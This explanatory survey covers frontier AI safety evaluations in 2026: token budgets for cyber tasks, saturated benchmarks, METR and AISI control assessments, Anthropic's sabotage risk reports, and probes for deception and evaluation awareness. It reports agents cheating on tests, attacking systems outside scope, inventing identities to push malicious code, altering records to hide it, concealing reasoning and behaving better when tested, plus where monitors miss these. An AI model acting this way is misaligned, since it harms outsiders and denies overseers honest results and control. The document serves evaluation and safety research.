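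AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint investigation with Irregular into how larger budgets affect models' success on cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. The larger budgets helped older models somewhat and models from November 2025 much more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A model that scores 5% on a small budget might score 30% on a large one, which could put it over a company's danger threshold.

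A single run is cheap. AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average at the highest limit and less than $60 for the most expensive attempt, while a few of Irregular's hardest puzzles cost nearly $100. The total grows because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If attempts cost $10 and one in four succeeds, each success costs $40, which an outsider can compare with what an attacker might expect to gain. The cost per success usually falls as the token budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong.

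AISI nevertheless kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for measuring time horizons. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, provided nobody mistakes the result for the most a model can do. Not all evaluators publish their token limits alongside their scores, though they should.

### When the tests become too easy

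A time horizon estimate is reliable only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it solves nearly all of them, including the longest, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200 hours.

To try to stay ahead of this problem, METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A few weeks later it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark was "nearly saturated". In January she had predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year.

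In May, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. It also warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The "at least" reflects a limit of the test, which could no longer measure how much better the model was. The figure covers software, machine learning and security tasks together, so it doesn't measure cyber ability alone. AISI ran into the same limit with its cyber tasks. Only six of them take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit.

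METR (2026) took a different approach with Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper bound on its abilities, but did not find one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on mistakes it saw the model make, earlier trends, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The judgment may well be right, but this evidence is weaker than a test the model had clearly failed.

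The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but these take a lot of researchers' time. One participant in a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said that METR's incomplete set of human completion times had already taken several researcher-years. They expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length, and the tasks to become less realistic because few jobs of more than 16 hours are self-contained. For cyber evaluations, it is probably better to make the targets harder to attack, and AISI is building new ranges with active defences. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues were warning in the title of their study that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

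### Cheating

A test also fails if the model can get the answer without solving the task, for example by attacking the test itself or using a published solution. Competitors often publish solutions to hacking puzzles after a competition, so a model may have seen them in training or may look them up during the test. Private tasks reduce this risk, and METR runs its own on open-weight models only through providers that don't keep the data.

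AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as using an action that is forbidden by the rules or outside the scope of the task as a shortcut to the goal. An automated monitor read the reasoning and actions of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five cheated, or tried to, in some of their cyber runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer.

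GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). Each model had 475 runs, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), so these rates equal about 67 and 37 runs. The true rates may be higher because the monitor could have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, so AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

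When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought often left out the cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts before it publishes any capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

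Cheating can make a measurement almost useless even when the testers catch it. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
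|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures may understate its ability, because it might have solved the tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving those runs out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

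A model that breaks into the scoring system of a hacking test has demonstrated a hacking skill, so there is some case for giving it credit. But it has not demonstrated the skill the task was meant to test, and a poorly secured test may be much easier to break into than a company's network. It is probably most useful to publish all the scores, as METR did, and to report break-ins separately.

### When the test reaches real systems

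Some models went beyond the test. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case that followed in late July 2026. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no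 resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These numbers do not give a reliable rate for either model, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as testers often do, so the agents had not broken out of their test environment. Errors in the instructions had also led some agents to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution, although others exceeded the task's limits even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. The behaviour had begun three days before AISI's general security monitoring detected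 it, as AISI had no system for watching the evaluation live. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped containment during cyber evaluations, according to CNAS, an American think tank. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the incident that METR and Redwood later investigated. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins in July and a fourth later. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

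The false instructions make the models' apparent intentions less alarming, but they don't reduce the concern about the safety of the tests. AISI could not determine when its own agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The maintainer they tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and faced the same risk whatever the agents believed.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding controls on which parts of the network an agent can reach. It is also introducing checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and live monitoring that can block actions outside the agreed scope. It plans to have METR review the incident. Anthropic went further in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

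A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would in a real attack, because real attackers can download tools and look things up. But cutting off the internet also prevents one of the most common forms of cheating. Small groups that use puzzles or simulated networks can usually avoid most of the danger by putting the target and the agent's tools on an isolated machine whose only outside connection is to the model. The agent then needs local copies of any tools it would otherwise download, but providing them is little work compared with dealing with an attack on someone else's software.

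## Assessing whether a developer can control its own AI agents

In AISI's July incident, agents acted against real people for three days before anyone noticed. Frontier developers run many more agents than AISI does and rely on them for much of their engineering. Control researchers study whether some of those agents, if they pursued aims of their own, could do serious harm before anyone noticed and stopped them.

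### Why assess a company over a period

A capability test usually examines one model around the time of its release, which leaves out much of what determines whether a company can control its agents. The same model is more dangerous at a company that lets it start jobs on its servers unsupervised than at one that checks its work. Companies also use models they have not released, and can change their agents' permissions or monitoring at any time. An assessment therefore has to cover a company's strongest internal models, what they do there and the safeguards around them, and it has to be repeated as these change.

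METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to assess companies rather than models, and intended to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a model release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, describes this approach as "much more promising" for misalignment risks than the usual assessment of a single model at public release.

The approach also has drawbacks. Only the company can show an outsider how it uses and monitors its agents, and the findings cover only the period the assessors examined. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March 2026 and it published on 19 May, so its findings were already nine weeks old at publication.

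### What METR found at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their models were improving. METR combined this information with system cards, other published research and its own tests of internal and public models. It then wrote a private report for each company and a public one about all four.

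METR based its assessment on six key facts, grouped under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take. METR found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies and could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. This finding rests partly on MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, in which agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills they would most need to hide from a company looking for them.

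To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests, and rated each on scales of overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach meant how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of its test environment or taking resources it was not supposed to use. Deceptiveness included lying to users and erasing evidence. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached and deceived, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour and to benchmarks that try to measure a model's propensities.

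This motive is rather limited. An agent might start extra copies of itself without permission to get more computing power for its task, but it would have little reason to keep them running once the task was done. The break-ins the companies disclosed later that summer mostly fit the same pattern of agents recklessly pursuing an assigned goal.

Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards. METR found that the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a good chance of catching a harmful plan. This conclusion rested partly on what the companies told METR about how their models were built, and on their statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. During three-week exercises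 inside Anthropic and OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research staff found gaps in internal monitoring. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, and that no deployment would have survived a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down.

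The second part of the conclusion is more informative than the first. "Plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities, and METR did not say how likely a small rogue deployment was. The limit on robustness is a firmer claim, which METR wrote that it could make without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But the limit depends on the company investigating, and a company whose monitoring misses the first signs may have no reason to investigate. The public report also covers four companies together and avoids inviting comparisons between them, so a reader cannot tell whether one is much worse protected than the rest.

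METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The next one it published, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered only Anthropic and addressed a different question: how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

### A developer's own case that the risk is low

A company can also write its own risk assessment and ask an outsider to review it. This takes the outsider much less work, but the company chooses the argument and most of the evidence. Anthropic has done this several times, and METR has reviewed three of the company's assessments of sabotage or misalignment risk.

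The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run for duties Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, running a persistent rogue deployment inside the company, and distorting decisions in major governments.

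Anthropic supported the conclusion with three general claims. It said that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It also said that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

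In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, its assessment of all nine routes, and the first of its three general claims. It "mostly" agreed with the other two. METR had read the unredacted report and an internal review by another Anthropic team, and had asked for further evidence on five points.

METR also used a method that other evaluators could copy fairly easily. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny in writing, such as that nobody had trained the model to silently lose a relevant capability and that nobody had seen it deliberately do badly on tests. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It then sought private interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, it had managed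 only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

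### What a model might not write down

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in 2025 was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have had to work out how to conceal its motives without ever putting the plan into words, which it thought very unlikely for such an unreliable model. METR replied that the model might not need a plan. Training could make the model instinctively avoid mentioning a misaligned goal, in which case its chain of thought would look innocent even if the model was misaligned.

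Reward hacking is the most concrete way this could happen. It means getting a high score in training through a trick, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Anthropic penalised the tricks it caught, which could teach a model to stop using them or to use them less visibly. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 had not learned concealment because the tricks caught in its code and the mentions of tricks caught in its reasoning had declined at the same rate. If the model were learning to hide its tricks, Anthropic argued, the mentions would have declined faster. METR did not find this convincing, because it is not obvious how fast either should decline in a model that is learning to hide both.

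A similar problem affects the alignment assessment, the set of tests in which Anthropic looks for bad behaviour. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Anthropic could look for signs of this evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, but METR thought that telling a test from real use might be simple enough for a model to do without written reasoning. Anthropic had also shown that its auditors could detect misbehaviour in models trained to misbehave. METR answered that those behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so detecting them is weak evidence that the auditors would catch something subtle or rare.

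The remaining significant objection concerned Anthropic's argument that the model was too weak to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research and training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR wrote that with none at all, the models of the time could conceivably have carried out such sabotage.

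Anthropic improved its report during METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published review listed 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. It therefore assesses Anthropic's argument after considerable outside help. For the next report, METR published separate reviews of the version it first received and of a later one, and advised readers to use the first. This is better practice because readers can judge what the developer could produce alone.

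That next report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was now about the alignment assessment. It still thought evaluation awareness might weaken the results, and this time it could also point to some mildly misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be others nobody had found. METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

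A developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet have evidence from its public use. Public use is also a weaker test of what agents would do inside the company, where they may have access to training systems and safeguards.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Anthropic's August 2026 report was far more ambitious, at 186 pages. It covers February to July and includes an unreleased model, so it comes closer to assessing the company over a period. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the report also raised Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

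Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It acknowledges that if they did have such misalignment, Anthropic's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the report's case depends heavily on the first two claims.

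Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" judgement on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. It describes none of this evidence in terms that strong. Several modest pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If models can recognise tests, both the current assessment and some of the reassuring experience with earlier models may be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

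Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

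| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | Main weakness METR found | What METR's agreement relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low but not negligible risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | The model might conceal bad aims without reasoning about it in writing | Limited capabilities and experience with earlier models |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from Opus 4.6 | Agreed | The alignment assessment might miss bad behaviour | Partly, weeks of public use without major incidents |
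| October 2026 | Low risk from models covered up to July 2026 | Agreed, as a best guess | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment | Mainly limited capabilities |

METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews, but its agreement came to depend little on Anthropic's evidence about alignment. METR also distinguished between its agreement and the reasons for it when it assessed automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

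Some invented numbers show why people's reasons for calling a risk low matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have hidden aims, be capable enough to act on them, and get past the safeguards. An optimist might put these chances at 2%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.04%. A sceptic who distrusts the alignment evidence might raise the first to 20% and keep the other two, which gives 0.4%. Both could reasonably call the risk low. If a stronger model raises the second chance from 5% to 50%, the optimist's estimate becomes 0.4% and the sceptic's 4%, which few people would call low. People who agree that the risk is low because capabilities are limited can therefore disagree about the next model, even if the company's safeguards don't change.

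The evidence that models have limited capabilities is also getting weaker. In October 2025, METR recommended finding ways to set an upper bound on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. It later could not set an upper bound for Mythos 5, one of the two main models in Anthropic's August report. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models thus depends on measurements that its own tests can no longer fully provide.

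In Anthropic's defence, nobody yet knows how to prove that a model has no hidden aims, and METR could find these weaknesses only because Anthropic had written its argument down. METR also made fairly practical suggestions alongside its objections to the first report. It asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings should change the conclusion. It recommended measuring how well the monitors catch known incidents and models trained to misbehave. It also wanted Anthropic to record incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers, since finding nothing concerning is weak evidence unless someone has searched carefully.

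In their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues could not check how hard Anthropic had looked. They described the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, because METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. Under METR's newer proposal for assessing loss-of-control risks, assessors would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment.

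## Using interpretability to check test results

METR's most persistent doubt about Anthropic's alignment evidence was that a model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Repeating the test would not help, because the model could recognise the repeat too, but interpretability offers another way to check.

### Evaluation awareness

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of an evaluation. A model may recognise a test from an artificial-looking prompt without saying so or changing its behaviour. Researchers call the awareness verbalised if it appears in the chain of thought, and unverbalised if it does not.

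Models now often say that they think they are being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises Apollo's September 2026 tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did so in 41 to 51% of samples. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a clean trend. When Apollo asked Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

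Unverbalised awareness is harder to measure, and estimates vary widely. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unverbalised awareness at a rate of 6.5% and verbalised awareness at 0.8%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the same model's system card, gives a rate of about 29% in audit scenarios. The estimates seem to depend heavily on which transcripts researchers examine and how they examine them.

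The evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted them. But *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports only small effects from a similar experiment on eight open-weight models and four benchmarks. Closed models may well behave differently, and the benchmarks were not Apollo's.

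A model may still behave differently in tests after its remarks about being tested are removed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to add optional labels called type hints to their code more often during tests. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning, a gap of 7.0% between test and ordinary use remained in one model and 65.3% in the other. This shows that a model can act on awareness of a test without writing it down, but not how often ordinary models do. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* used other models trained in the same way and found that they put nearly all of their awareness into words unless told to answer without reasoning.

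### How the tools work

Let a be the list of activations at one layer of a model, often several thousand numbers long. A linear probe, the simplest tool, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + c)))

To train a deception probe, researchers first need texts that differ mainly in honesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a method in which they tell a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person and have it make simple factual statements, for example about the blue whale. They record the model's activations and fit the weights w and the constant c that best separate the two groups. They then set an alarm threshold, often at the score that only 1% of ordinary honest answers exceed. Finally, they test the probe on quite different lies to check whether it has learned only the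 wording of the training prompts. The study found that no single probe suited every kind of deception.

An awareness probe is trained to distinguish test prompts from real conversations using a model's internal activations. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes could do this in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model represented them as artificial. However, a probe might be detecting a difference in format or subject that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

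Sparse autoencoders do not require researchers to choose a concept in advance. An autoencoder is a small network that converts the activations into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

f = ReLU(Ea + e), â = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimise |a − â|² + λ(f1 + f2 + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once, so only a few entries in f are active for any text. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name is only their best guess at what the feature represents.

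Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

a′ = a + αv

Here v is a direction associated with a concept, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used this method on six open-weight models, with directions drawn from the contrast between evaluations and real conversations. If a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, but in 10% after researchers steer it away from test awareness, the original 2% was probably an underestimate.

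The 10% could also come from damage to the model, so researchers should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Steering reduced the model's ability to tell tests from real use and changed its results on other tasks, while random directions reproduced none of these effects. Steering also modestly reduced the model's accuracy on general tasks, so it can have side effects even in a well-controlled experiment.

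| Tool | Question it helps answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited chain of thought | Do remarks about testing change behaviour? | Permission to write part of the model's reasoning |
| Probe | Does this transcript resemble known deception or awareness? | Activations from the runs and from training examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts are active, including unexpected ones? | Activations from a very large amount of text |
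| Steering | What does the model do when a concept is weaker or stronger? | Permission to change activations during a run |

Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to try to rebuild the activation from that description. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes Transluce's version, which compresses activations into a short list of concepts and answers questions from that list. The tool could detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and secret hints that the model had used. Such answers are easier to read than probe scores, but they can be wrong even when they are fluent.

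### How many alarms are right

Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. An evaluator runs it on 10,000 transcripts, of which 50 are deceptive. It flags 45 of the 50 deceptive transcripts and about 100 of the 9,950 honest ones, so only 31% of the roughly 145 flagged transcripts are deceptive.

The result depends on how rare deception is. If half of the transcripts were deceptive, the same probe would raise 4,500 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be right. Researchers often test probes on balanced sets like this, so a probe that looks nearly perfect in a paper may mostly raise false alarms in real use.

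Papers usually summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive transcript above a random honest one. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of cases when it wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it wrongly flagged 1%. If those rates held for the 10,000 transcripts above, the stricter setting would catch about nine of the 50, and only about one in twelve flags would be correct.

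False alarms are a bigger problem in long agent runs if the probe scores every step. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, about 40% of honest 50-step runs would contain at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in practice, which would lower that figure. Evaluators should say whether a false-alarm rate is per step or per run.

The first probe is still useful, because an evaluator can find 45 deceptive transcripts by reading the 145 it flags instead of all 10,000. But a flag is only a reason to investigate, and an evaluator who reported every flagged transcript as deceptive would overstate the problem about threefold.

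### What the independent groups found

FAR.AI's *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of probes for monitoring agents. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They trained probes on nine open-weight models and tested them on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in the answer themselves, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

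On SHADE-Arena, a standard set of tests in which agents are given a hidden task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger at a strict threshold. With 1% false alarms on the biggest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large model. The probe was also much cheaper to run. However, the competing monitors could not read the agents' chain of thought, which a company's own monitor often can. The agents were also instructed to misbehave, and spontaneous deception may look different inside a model.

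FAR.AI's results on hidden goals are more directly relevant to evaluators. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the prompt said that the user was a business customer, a probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt said that the user was on a free plan, the model behaved normally and the probe caught only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not have "believed" it had the goal in that role. Probes can therefore miss a goal that is dormant during the test, much as ordinary behavioural tests can.

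Across eight models with hidden goals, a simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8%. It asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared how likely it was to answer yes or no, which requires only log-probabilities. An evaluator without white-box access should probably try this method first.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, is less encouraging about probes. It reports tests of lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. When prompts told the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide particular behaviours and used the chain of thought to check that the models knew what they were hiding. On these models, the balanced accuracy of a probe built by Apollo's 2025 method fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Balanced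 accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, and guessing scores 0.5. A model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, though the way the researchers selected the lies favoured this detector.

Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the code for Apollo's original study set the alarm threshold, which they could do only because the code was public. Apollo had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but the corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

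Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the AISI models, probably because they used more varied training data and probes that read several layers and many words at once. Their weakest result was an AUROC of 63% on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. They argue that this model did not really know about its hidden behaviour when asked, and the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of that behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe has failed or the model was not lying.

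Goodfire has a method for detecting evaluation awareness that needs less access. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri (2026) calculated how likely a model was to write "The user might be testing" at the end of each sentence of its reasoning, whether or not the model actually wrote it. On the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, this calculation distinguished prompts in a safety test from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.79 from a single run, while counting actual remarks about testing reached only 0.75 after 100 runs. The signal is too weak to judge an individual transcript, and some of it may come from the dangerous subjects in the test prompts. But the method gave some signal even before the model began to reason, so it can help find unrealistic prompts with little compute before a long evaluation.

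Timaeus's work is further from practical use. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters in a model with 14 million parameters by measuring how the model's components responded to changes in the data. It checked the clusters in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than that.

All of these results come from open-weight models. A trained probe cannot be transferred directly to a closed model, because its weights refer to the activations of the network it was trained on. The methods may carry over if a developer grants access, and model size does not seem to be the obstacle. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes running standard tools in a single night on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. But closed models were trained differently, which could make their deception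 easier or harder to detect, so the methods' error rates need to be measured again on those models.

*AgentDecept* used a partial substitute for probing Google's closed Gemini directly. It fed Gemini transcripts into a small open-weight model and ran the probe on that model's activations. Any group can do this with transcripts it already has. This method can flag suspicious behaviour, but it cannot show what Gemini itself was representing at the time.

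### Apollo's case for deeper access

In May 2026 Apollo and AVERI argued that outside evaluators need white-box access to keep their tests for loss of control credible, because models are increasingly aware of being evaluated. Reading the chain of thought reveals only the awareness that a model verbalises, and models may become better at concealing the rest. Training can also teach a model to avoid unsafe answers without removing the internal representation behind them. Evaluators therefore need activations to detect what may not show in the answers, and steering to test whether good behaviour depends on evaluation awareness.

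Apollo Research asks for at least access to raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer steers its model away from test awareness in its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. They should get whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators do not need it.

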